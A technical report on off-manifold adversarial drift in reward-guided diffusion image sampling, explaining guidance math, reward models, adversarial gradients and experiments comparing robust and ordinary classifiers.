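# Off-manifold adversarial drift in reward-guided diffusion sampling

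## How a reward steers a diffusion model, and how the score can mislead

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes pictures by removing noise step by step. In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used an image classifier to steer a diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird". In one run, the classifier's loss became low, as it would be for a convincing picture of the bird, but the guidance had failed.

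Reward guidance steers a diffusion model using a reward model, which is any network or formula that gives an image one number, such as the probability that it shows an indigo bird or a prediction of how much people would like it. During generation, the sampling program computes the gradient of that number, which is the direction of change in the image that raises the number fastest, and adds a push in that direction to the denoising steps. The diffusion model's weights stay frozen, so a new goal needs no new training. In *RadAG*, Jeon and Kim (2026) applied a less compute-intensive variant to the text-to-image model FLUX.2, with predicted preference and predicted beauty as the rewards.

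Off-manifold adversarial drift is one way reward guidance can fail. The reward score rises while the image looks worse to people, because the sample has moved towards patterns that the reward model scores highly but the diffusion model would almost never produce without guidance. Researchers disagree about the cause, and their disagreement depends on details of how sampling works.

### From noise to a picture

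To a computer an image is a long list of numbers, $x_0$. Training a diffusion model begins by spoiling such images. In the formulation of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the noised image at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, an independent draw for each number in the list, and $\bar\alpha_t$ follows a preset schedule from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, so $x_1$ is a photograph with a trace of grain and $x_{1000}$ is, for practical purposes, static. A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and $t$, and training adjusts it to predict the noise $\varepsilon$, with the squared error as penalty.

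Generation runs the other way. The sampler draws pure noise $x_T$ and repeats

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z$$

until it reaches $x_0$. Here $\alpha_t$ is the single-step version of the schedule ($\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to $t$), $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. The coefficient $c_t = (1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ fixes how much of the predicted noise comes off in one step. Each pass subtracts a little of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds a little new noise back, except for the last pass, which adds none.

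Flow models, such as the FLUX family, replace this chain with a smooth path from noise to image that the sampler follows numerically. The same ideas apply, but papers number time differently. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, count from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, the reverse of Ho and colleagues. In this report, early steps are the noisy ones at the start of sampling, and late steps are the nearly clean ones at the end.

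The predicted noise also gives an estimate of the direction in which $x_t$ would become more probable. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of noised images at step $t$. Then $-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ estimates the gradient $\nabla \log p_t(x_t)$, which statisticians call the score. The name "base score" distinguishes this gradient from the unrelated score that a reward model assigns.

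With the base score the sampler can guess the finished picture from any intermediate one. Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics, gives the guess as

$$\hat x_0(x_t) = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] = \frac{x_t + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} \approx \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The clean-image estimate $\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]$ is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy image $x_t$, each weighted by its probability given $x_t$. No other guess has a smaller mean squared error. *Zero-Shot Solving of Imaging Inverse Problems via Noise-Refined Likelihood Guided Diffusion Models* (2025) derives this by splitting the error of any guess into a part that no guess can remove and the squared distance between that guess and the average.

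However, an average of realistic images may not look realistic. If a noisy image could equally well become a cat facing left or a cat facing right, the clean-image estimate is a blur of the two, which the model would hardly ever produce as a final image. As sampling nears its end, the possible final images become more alike, so the estimate sharpens.

### The guidance rule and its target

Suppose the goal is an image with the class label $y$. Bayes' rule splits the required gradient in two:

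$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t \mid y) = \nabla\log p_t(x_t) + \nabla\log p_t(y \mid x_t).$$

The diffusion model already supplies the first term, and the second is the gradient of a classifier's log-probability. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained a classifier on noised images to supply it and multiplied its gradient by a constant. Put any differentiable reward $r$ in place of the log-probability and the rule becomes

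$$\text{guided score} = \nabla\log p_t(x_t) + \lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\, r\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big).$$

The sampler replaces the base score with the guided score and is otherwise unchanged. The factor $\lambda$ is the guidance scale. The reward is computed on the clean-image estimate because most reward models are trained on finished images and are unreliable on noisy ones. Computing the gradient therefore requires differentiating through the reward model and then the denoiser. A classifier trained on noised images, like that of Dhariwal and Nichol, takes $x_t$ directly, so its gradient doesn't pass through the denoiser, but each goal requires its own training run.

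Dhariwal and Nichol found that the score could mislead even at $\lambda = 1$, the value that Bayes' rule calls for. When they guided a model that had no class labels of its own, the classifier gave the intended classes a probability of around 50% on samples that did not look like those classes. Raising $\lambda$ brought the probability to nearly 100% and made the samples match the classes. For the class "Pembroke Welsh corgi", $\lambda = 10$ produced recognizable corgis, while $\lambda = 1$ did not. Stronger guidance can therefore correct a misleading score, at least over some range, although most later concerns are about strong guidance causing one.

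Text-to-image systems also commonly use classifier-free guidance, which steers without a reward model by mixing the base scores of a diffusion model that has the label or prompt and one that does not. Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced this method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They wrote that the older method, which mixes a classifier's gradient into sampling, looks like an attempt to confuse the classifier with an adversarial attack.

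What the guidance rule is meant to sample is the reward-tilted distribution,

$$\tilde p(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}{Z},$$

where $p$ is the base model's distribution over finished images and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If one picture's reward is a point higher than another's, tilting multiplies its relative probability by $e^\lambda$, which is about 2.7 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 148 at $\lambda = 5$. The same distribution also solves an optimization problem, which Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, take as the common objective of the whole family of methods. Among all distributions $\rho$, the tilted one maximizes

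$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}[r(x)] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, p).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $\rho$ departs from the base distribution, and which Uehara and colleagues label "naturalness". Under this definition, guidance balances reward against naturalness rather than maximizing reward alone, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

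Sampling exactly from the target distribution would require the second term in the guidance rule to be the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \mid x_t]$. The expectation is an average over every finished image that $x_t$ could still become, and it is intractable in general. Samplers therefore approximate it, either by evaluating the reward once at the clean-image estimate or by using plug-in estimates, which replace the full average with one or a few sampled images.

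### The reward models in common use

The oldest rewards are ImageNet classifiers, networks trained to sort ImageNet photographs into labelled classes. The reward is the log-probability of the chosen class. Shen and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained only on clean photographs.

The LAION Aesthetic Score, a widely used measure of beauty, predicts how people would rate an image's beauty. It applies a small stack of linear layers to embeddings from CLIP, a network that turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space. Christoph Schuhmann trained those layers on three sets of ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of the predictor, identifies them as AVA, which covers pictures from the photography site dpchallenge.com; SAC, which covers the output of text-to-image models; and LAION-Logos, which covers images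 from the web-scraped LAION-5B collection and was meant to teach the predictor about images with text in them. The score therefore depends on CLIP's features and on a rather particular mix of raters. Schuhmann also tried other models but kept the simple linear design because, in a remark the audit quotes, it "worked best just from visual inspection".

HPSv2 (the second Human Preference Score), PickScore and ImageReward all take the prompt into account as well as the picture, and all learned from human preferences. PickScore's data come from Pick-a-Pic, an open collection of choices by users of text-to-image models. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, describe the usual recipe for such models. People see two images for the same prompt $c$ and pick a winner $x^w$ over a loser $x^l$. The Bradley–Terry model then sets the probability of that choice to

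$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

and training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, and only for pairs that somebody compared. Nothing in it pins down the reward of an image unlike any in the dataset. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes a related complaint, that such losses may ignore the overall distribution of the data and reward superficial shortcuts.

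Some experiments compute the reward with a formula instead of a neural network. Dandapanthula and Boffi, for instance, measured "blueness" as the average of the blue channel minus the averages of the red and green channels. Such rewards have little commercial value, but anyone can work out exactly what raises them.

### Three ways for a high score to mislead

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. Nearly every choice of those numbers gives static, and the choices that give something like a photograph fill only a thin region of the space, called the data manifold. In geometry, a manifold is a smooth surface, possibly curved and of lower dimension than the space around it. Researchers assume as a working hypothesis that images lie on such a surface, but nobody has written down its equation. In practice, they use the term for the region where the base model puts nearly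 all its probability. Off-manifold drift is the movement of a guided sample out of that region.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network's output changes disproportionately. An adversarial gradient is a direction in image space along which a small change has this effect. Reward hacking is a broader term for a rise in the measured reward without a rise in what the reward was meant to measure. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*. In the first, the reward function has a shortcut, and the hacked samples remain hard to tell from ordinary ones. In the second, the samples have left the support of the base model, which is the set of images to which it gives any probability.

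That division is useful, but it groups together cases that look quite different. In the purest adversarial case, a pattern raises the score but means nothing to a viewer. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) describes samples with extremely high rewards that are full of high-frequency noise, meaning variation from one pixel to the next, which people either cannot see or cannot make sense of. It calls them adversarial examples against the reward model and places them outside the high-probability regions of the training data. Such samples can fit both of Tang and colleagues' headings. An image with an invisible pattern looks like a shortcut because it is hard to tell from an ordinary image by eye, but the manifold is so thin that a change too small to see can still move the image off it.

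A score can also go up on a natural-looking image that ignores the prompt. Dandapanthula and Boffi asked FLUX.1 for a split scene, with a miner above and below ground and a family dinner fading in on the opposite side, and guided it with ImageReward. Ordinary guidance produced a single dramatic picture of a miner and dropped the split. When they rewarded brightness inside a circle at the top right relative to the rest of the frame, guidance raised the reward by removing the welder the prompt had asked for. The reward model itself can favor such images. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that its own reward model tends to rank an attractive image with a slight mismatch to the prompt above a plainer one that follows it strictly. Whether such pictures count as off-manifold depends on whether the manifold includes all natural images or only those the base model is likely to produce for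 the prompt. For example, when a brightness reward turns a black duck white, the result may be a realistic duck, but the base model would rarely produce it for the prompt "black duck".

In the remaining case, each image is fine on its own but the set lacks variety. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reported this under human-preference rewards, where the outputs collapsed onto recurring styles, colours and visual templates that the reward model scored highly. That work fine-tuned the diffusion model instead of guiding a frozen one, but guidance also tends to reduce variety. Dhariwal and Nichol measured precision, which tracks how realistic the samples are, and recall, which tracks how much of the variety in real images they cover. For their class-conditional model at 256 by 256 pixels, the figures changed as follows.

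| Guidance scale | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The samples became more realistic, on this measure, while their variety halved. They crowded together on a small part of the manifold, which is the opposite of drifting off it. Some loss of variety is also expected under the reward-tilted distribution, since tilting towards a reward takes probability away from everything that scores low. A fall in diversity alone is therefore poor evidence of drift.

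### Why exact tilting stays on the support

The tilted density is a product, $p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}$, divided by a constant. Where the base model's density $p(x)$ is zero the product is zero, whatever the guidance scale and however large the (finite) reward. The optimization view leads to the same place. Dandapanthula and Boffi write the objective in terms of the density ratio $f(x) = \rho(x)/p(x)$, as

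$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[f(x)\,(\lambda r(x) - \log f(x))\big],$$

which is an average over the base model's own images. Maximizing it point by point, with the condition that $f$ averages to 1, gives $f(x) \propto e^{\lambda r(x)}$. The solution reweights images that the base model can already produce and has no means of adding one. A distribution that did put probability outside the support would have an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence, and no gain in reward could pay for that.

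A simple example has three possible images, with rewards of 0, 2 and 100. The base model produces the first with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.1 and the third never. Tilting with $\lambda = 1$ changes the first two probabilities to about 0.55 and 0.45, and with $\lambda = 3$ the second image's probability rises to about 0.98. The third image's probability stays at zero in both cases, despite its much higher reward.

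Exact tilting never chooses the third image in this example only because the image's base probability is exactly zero. If that probability were $10^{-30}$, exact tilting at $\lambda = 1$ would choose the image almost every time, because $e^{100}$ is about $10^{43}$. A trained diffusion model rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, so in practice exact tilting offers only partial protection, and how much depends on the range of the reward. If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by $R$, tilting can multiply the probability of any region by at most $e^{\lambda R}$. For a reward between 1 and 10 and $\lambda = 1$, the limit is about 8,100, so a kind of image that the base model makes once in a billion samples would still appear less than once in 100,000. At $\lambda = 5$, the limit is above $10^{19}$, which rules out very little.

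If guided samples land in a region where the base model has zero probability, the tilted distribution therefore cannot be the cause, and some approximation in the sampler must have taken them there. Samples can also leave the manifold of natural images without leaving the base model's support, because the learned distribution may include unnatural images that were not in the training data, and exact tilting can favor them. Exact tilting can also produce images that are very improbable under the base model if their reward is high enough and $\lambda$ is large enough. These explanations are hard to tell apart in a real image model because nobody can compute the exact tilted distribution for comparison.

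The literature contains three competing explanations for the drift. The first is that the gradients of reward networks are fragile, so following them can change the reward a lot while barely changing the visible content. The second is that guidance pushes the sample, or the noise behind it, outside the diffusion model's training distribution, where its denoising is no longer reliable. The third is that the sampler's approximations make it overshoot the reward-tilted distribution, even when the reward is a simple formula and the base model is perfect.

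## The explanation from fragile reward gradients

Reward guidance and adversarial attacks on image classifiers use almost the same computation. In projected gradient descent, a standard attack, the attacker chooses a target class, computes the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for that class, moves the image a short distance along it and repeats. If the image moves more than a fixed distance from the original, the attacker projects it back within that distance, so that a person sees little or no change. A guided sampler also moves an image repeatedly along a network's gradient, but it uses denoising steps instead of this projection. If the first explanation of drift is right, guidance amounts to an adversarial attack on that network.

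The denoiser restrains the image less strictly than the attacker's distance limit does. It removes whatever it predicts to be noise, but nothing caps how far a sample can travel in total over a few hundred steps.

*NatADiff* (2025) deliberately uses classifier guidance to generate images that mislead a classifier. One of its experiments drew 50 samples at each of four guidance strengths between 20 and 200 and tested them on three classifiers. The attack succeeded more often as the strength rose, and the paper concludes that it works by the same mechanism as ordinary guidance. Because the attack was deliberate, these results don't show that guidance becomes an attack by accident. That claim needs evidence about the gradients of the reward models themselves.

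### A suspicion about the metrics

Ho and Salimans raised the possibility in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, as a question about how researchers measure image quality. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes real and generated images through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and fits a Gaussian distribution to each set of internal features. With means $\mu_r, \mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r, \Sigma_g$ for the real and generated sets,

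$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

and lower is better. The Inception Score uses the same network and rises when it labels each image confidently. Suppose guidance adds patterns that fool the guiding classifier, and the patterns also fool Inception, as adversarial patterns often do when they pass from one network to another. Both measures could then improve while the pictures stayed as they were. Ho and Salimans asked whether classifier guidance does well on them "simply because it is adversarial against such classifiers".

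They answered by removing the classifier. Classifier-free guidance replaces the predicted noise with

$$(1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - w\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t),$$

where $c$ is the class label and $w$ sets the strength. The formula contains no classifier gradient, so a step along it is not a gradient attack on a classifier. As they varied $w$, FID and the Inception Score traded off much as they do under classifier guidance. An attack on the metrics therefore cannot be the whole reason that guidance improves them. The experiment leaves open whether a classifier's gradient, where a sampler does use one, brings adversarial patterns along with the improvement.

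### What training leaves undetermined

Training a classifier rewards it for correct outputs and places no direct demand on its gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed how much freedom this leaves. A classifier computes a raw number $f_i(x)$, called a logit, for each class $i$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

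$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of each softmax probability by $e^{g(x)}$. This factor cancels, so the probabilities, loss and accuracy stay the same. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function.

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, took this as a reason to distrust the gradients used in guidance. The result does not support that conclusion, because guidance follows the gradient of $\log p_i$, which is the same for any two classifiers that give the same probability to every possible image. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves note that the trick changes the gradients of the logits but not those of the loss. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax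 Scores* (2023) showed the difference on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. After a change of this kind, heatmaps computed from the logits were badly distorted, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities stayed the same. The trick would matter for a sampler that used a raw logit as its reward. It does not carry over to human-preference models, where adding a function of the image would alter the comparisons that the model learned from.

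A second construction by Srinivas and Fleuret does affect the gradients that guidance uses. They add a fine ripple to the loss, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, with a small height $\epsilon$ and a high frequency $m$. The loss changes by at most $\epsilon$, but its slope can change by up to $m\epsilon$ along each of the image's $D$ numbers, for a total of up to $m\epsilon D$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 1{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slopes of a 128 by 128 colour image, which has 49,152 numbers, can change by a total of up to 49,152. Two classifiers of practically equal quality can therefore point a sampler in different directions. Srinivas and Fleuret add that the loss gradient is close to zero where a classifier is very confident, so small chance effects of training can dominate it there.

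A ripple of height 0.001 cannot raise a score by more than 0.002, however long a sampler follows it. Ripples can make a gradient useless for guidance, but a falsely high score requires a direction along which the reward rises steeply and keeps rising.

The two failures look different in practice. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald et al., 2024) guided a small diffusion model that draws one of four kinds of sports ball on a white background. When a classifier trained only on clean images was given the noisy intermediate ones, its gradients at successive steps were almost perpendicular, as random directions in a high-dimensional space would be. At the end, the classifier assigned only 15.6% of the images to the target class, below the 25% expected from guessing. Guidance failed, but the score was low too, so the failure was easy to see. Off-manifold adversarial drift requires a gradient that raises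 the score effectively but guides the image poorly in other respects.

### Gradients that people can recognize

Whether a gradient makes visual sense depends on how the network was trained. In adversarial training, a classifier learns to correctly label training images that have been altered by an attack. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) describe the findings that followed in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the gradients of these robust classifiers highlight the parts of an image that matter to people. Santurkar and colleagues then made simple pictures by following those gradients, without a generative model. Kaur and colleagues named the phenomenon "perceptually aligned gradients" and also found it in classifiers smoothed with random noise. The name now covers several related observations, including that gradients averaged over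 noisy copies of an image look sharper than ordinary ones.

Srinivas and colleagues show a robust classifier's gradients beside the base score of a diffusion model, and the two look alike. An ordinary classifier's gradients look different from both. Their explanation connects fragile gradients to the data manifold. At an image $x$ on the manifold, split the gradient of a classifier's output $f$ into a part that runs along the manifold and a part $P^\perp\nabla f$ perpendicular to it. A small random change $u$ to the image alters the output by about $\nabla f\cdot u$. If $u$ is Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$, the average squared alteration is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$, and if only the perpendicular part of the noise remains, it is $\sigma^2\|P^\perp\nabla f\|^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

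$$\frac{\text{sensitivity to off-manifold noise}}{\text{sensitivity to all noise}} = \frac{\|P^\perp\nabla f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the share of the gradient that points off the manifold. In the limit of small noise, a classifier's gradients therefore run along the manifold exactly when the classifier is relatively insensitive to changes off the manifold.

Suppose that natural images near some 128 by 128 picture could vary in 1,000 independent directions. A gradient spread evenly across all 49,152 available directions would have about 98% of its squared length pointing off the manifold. Ordinary training doesn't discourage this, because all its images lie on the manifold. Adversarial training does, but only indirectly, because its attacks don't distinguish between directions on and off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues measured off-manifold robustness in several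 kinds of robust classifier and found that it was associated with perceptual alignment. They also found that too much robustness can reduce accuracy.

### A robust classifier as the guide

Kawar and colleagues put a classifier with such gradients inside a diffusion sampler. An off-the-shelf robust classifier was unsuitable because the sampler needs gradients for noisy images, so they trained one that takes the noise level as an input. For each training image, they drew a random diffusion step $t$, added the noise for that step, attacked the noisy image and trained the classifier to label the result correctly. The attack took at most seven steps and stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake. It changed the image by a vector of length at most 0.5. A change of length 0.5 alters each of the image's 49,152 numbers by about 0.002 if spread evenly.

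They argue that this training rules out manipulated gradients because the attacks depend on the gradients. Strictly speaking, the gradients could still be manipulated by adding the same function to every logit, since this doesn't change the gradient of the loss, which the attack follows. But adversarial training does penalize any direction along which the loss rises steeply within the attack's radius, and those are the directions a sampler could exploit.

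To test the robust classifier, Kawar and colleagues used it to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's class-conditional ImageNet model at 128 by 128 pixels and generated 50,000 images, 50 for each class. They compared it with Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier, which was trained on noisy images but not on attacked ones. They ran each classifier at its best guidance scale, 1 for the robust one and 0.5 for the ordinary one.

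| Measure | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| FID | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |

Precision is especially relevant here because it estimates the share of generated images that fall within the region occupied by real ones. By that estimate, 22% of the samples lay outside the region with the ordinary classifier and 18% with the robust one. The table alone does not show that robust gradients were responsible, since the robust classifier ran at twice the scale, and stronger guidance raises precision and lowers recall with any classifier. A sweep over scales settles this by comparing the classifiers at equal scales. At scale 1, the robust classifier had higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and higher recall (0.56 against 0.53). At scale 4, its precision was 0.89 against 0.86 and its recall was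 0.39 against 0.37. It matched or beat the ordinary classifier on both measures at every scale tested.

These measures rely on neural networks too, so Kawar and colleagues also asked people. They made 200 pairs of images, each pair with the same class and random seed, and asked which image was more realistic and matched its label better. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favored the robust classifier's image and 32.4% the ordinary one's. In the rest, raters saw no difference. Among raters who chose a side, most preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of the pairs and the ordinary one's in 31.5%. In a few cases, the ordinary classifier gave better lighting, saturation or focus.

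The survey is good evidence that robust gradients guide better, because an adversarial pattern that fools a network should not raise a human's rating. It is weaker evidence of why they guide better, because the question covered realism and correctness together and raters did not report which defects they saw. Images guided by a robust classifier might rate higher because the classifier adds fewer meaningless patterns or because its gradient carries more information about the shape of an object such as a hen.

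### Guidance by networks trained on clean images

Both classifiers in that comparison had noisy images in their training data, whereas most reward models are trained only on clean ones. Shen and colleagues studied guidance by models trained only on clean images, which they call training-free guidance. They plotted ResNet-50's loss at every step of the failed "indigo bird" run and of a successful one, and compared it with the loss on 100 real images of indigo birds from ImageNet. In both runs the loss swung up and down during the early steps and then fell quickly, and the failed run's loss ended about as low as that of the real images.

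Their analysis shows why a low loss is poor evidence of success. They treat guidance as ordinary optimization. Under standard assumptions about the smoothness of the loss, each guidance step multiplies the loss by at most $1-\kappa_1$. The denoising step that follows may undo part of the gain, and they assume that it raises the loss by a factor of at most $1/(1-\kappa_2)$, with $\kappa_2$ smaller than $\kappa_1$. The loss after both is then at most

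$$\frac{1-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_2}$$

times what it was before. With $\kappa_1 = 0.10$ and $\kappa_2 = 0.05$, for instance, 50 steps bring the loss below 7% of its starting value. Nothing in the argument refers to what the picture looks like. The assumption about $\kappa_2$ is plausible only for the later steps, when denoising changes the image little, which fits the early swings in the plots.

Shen and colleagues examined the gradients directly by removing the diffusion model. Starting from a random background, they took 1,000 gradient steps towards a class, "cock" or "goldfinch", with each of several classifiers. An adversarially robust classifier produced a vivid picture of the bird, and a classifier trained on noisy images produced a fainter but recognizable one. An ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognizable, although it can identify both birds in photographs. These pictures are the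 most direct evidence for the first explanation because, without a sampler, neither the sampler's approximations nor a confused denoiser can have caused the difference. However, they cover only two classes, and a random background is a harder starting point than the clean-image estimates on which ResNet-50 works in real guidance.

### How noise smooths a loss

Shen and colleagues explain the pictures by smoothness. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance changes its output by at most $L$ times that distance. A small $L$ rules out adversarial examples of the usual kind. Their Proposition 3.2 starts with a loss $\ell$ whose size never exceeds $C$ but which may be as jagged as one likes. It then averages the loss over noisy copies of the input:

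$$\hat\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[\ell(x+\sigma_t\varepsilon)\big].$$

The averaged loss is Lipschitz with constant $C\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma_t^2)}$, or about $0.8\,C/\sigma_t$.

The proof takes the slope of $\hat\ell$ in any direction $u$ of length 1. Moving $x$ slightly is equivalent to moving the centre of the noise, so the derivative can act on the Gaussian density instead of on the jagged loss. This gives

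$$u\cdot\nabla\hat\ell(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+\sigma_t\varepsilon)\,(u\cdot\varepsilon)\big] \le \frac{C}{\sigma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\,|u\cdot\varepsilon| = \frac{C}{\sigma_t}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}.$$

The last step holds because $u\cdot\varepsilon$ is a single standard Gaussian variable, whose average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the result does not depend on the number of pixels. For example, a loss that jumps from 0 to $C$ at some boundary has an infinite slope there, but averaging turns the jump into a ramp with a slope of at most $0.4\,C/\sigma_t$.

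The proposition also limits how fast the gradient can change from place to place. The paper gives this limit as $2C/\sigma_t$, but the integral in its proof comes to $2C/\sigma_t^2$. The limits on the slope and on its rate of change both loosen as the noise shrinks. At $\sigma_t = 0.5$ the slope is at most $1.6\,C$, and at $\sigma_t = 0.01$ it can reach $80\,C$, so noise offers little protection in the late steps.

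The proposition doesn't fully describe real classifiers. It applies only if something keeps the probabilities away from zero, because the usual classification loss, $-\log p_i$, has no upper limit. It also describes one fixed loss averaged over noise, but training on noisy images produces a different network, whose loss need not equal that average. And an upper limit on the noise-trained classifier's steepness doesn't establish that the clean-trained one is steep in the directions that guidance follows. The evidence for that has to come from the gradient pictures.

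Training-free guidance has one protection that the comparison leaves out. Its reward gradient passes through the denoiser, and a formula in one of Shen and colleagues' other proofs shows what happens on the way:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big) \;\propto\; \mathrm{Cov}[x_0 \mid x_t]\;\nabla_{\hat x_0}\,\ell(\hat x_0).$$

The covariance matrix records how the possible finished images differ from one another. If none of them differ in some direction, the matrix multiplies that part of the reward gradient by zero. A perfect denoiser would therefore block a pixel pattern that appears in none of the images still possible. An attack can get through only if the real denoiser's derivative is inaccurate or the pattern uses directions in which the possible images vary, such as fine texture. Some samplers skip the denoiser's derivative to save computation, and they lose this filter. One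 such sampler is Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion, one of the methods that Shen and colleagues compare with their own. One version of it instead keeps the sample near the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images.

### The test with random augmentation

If roughness is the problem, averaging the reward over altered copies of the image should help, and it requires no retraining. Shen and colleagues used random shifts, resizing, colour changes and cut-out patches rather than Gaussian noise, which they judged would require too many copies because an image has so many dimensions. At each step, the sampler alters the clean-image estimate in ten ways and follows the average of the reward gradients. In the experiment without a diffusion model, ten alterations were enough for the bird's colour and shape to emerge from ResNet-50's gradients. Averaging increased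 the time per step only from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds, because the reward network needs much less computation than the diffusion model.

They then added augmentation to FreeDoM, an existing training-free method, and guided a diffusion model of celebrity faces towards 1,000 targets of each of three types. Distance measures how far the result is from the target, and lower is better in every column.

| Target | Distance, FreeDoM | Distance, improved | FID, FreeDoM | FID, improved |
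|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation map | 1657.0 | 1575.7 | 38.65 | 33.31 |
| Sketch | 34.21 | 30.41 | 52.18 | 41.26 |
| Text | 11.17 | 10.72 | 46.13 | 41.25 |

On ImageNet with text prompts, they guided sampling with one version of CLIP and judged the match between image and prompt with a larger version, to avoid giving credit to adversarial images. The score rose from 25.9 to 27.7. They also report that FreeDoM sometimes produced badly shaped objects, which they attribute to adversarial gradients.

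An attack would normally lower the distance and spoil the images, so the first explanation predicts that a smoother reward will lower both the distance and FID. However, the improved method also changes the step size. It uses Polyak's rule, which takes longer steps where the gradient is small. Shen and colleagues had a separate reason to expect gains from this rule, which was that 50 steps were too few for FreeDoM to reach distant targets. They give no quality scores for augmentation alone. In one table, the values in a row labelled "CLIP Score" rise with the number of alterations, but they are running times.

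One competing method, Loss-Guided Diffusion with Monte Carlo, offers some evidence about smoothing by itself. It averages over Gaussian copies of the clean-image estimate, ten in these experiments, and had the lowest ImageNet score of the five methods, 24.3. Ten copies may be too few, as Shen and colleagues' argument about dimensions suggests, but the method closest to their proposition did not benefit from smoothing.

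In a further experiment, they guided a model of human movement towards a target position and away from obstacles. They left out augmentation because a formula computed the loss, and they did not expect a formula to produce adversarial gradients. The first explanation supports that expectation, but it does not easily explain why guidance can also exploit simple colour formulas.

### Sharp rewards and flattened ones

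The experiments so far used classifiers, CLIP and other recognition networks. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) extends the argument to models of human preference. Its experiments concern fine-tuning, which changes the diffusion model's weights to raise the reward, whereas guidance leaves the weights frozen. But both methods follow the gradient of the reward with respect to the image, so a fragile gradient could misdirect either.

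They define the sharpness of a reward $r$ as the average amount by which the reward drops at the worst point within a small distance $\rho$ of an image:

$$S_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x) - \min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big].$$

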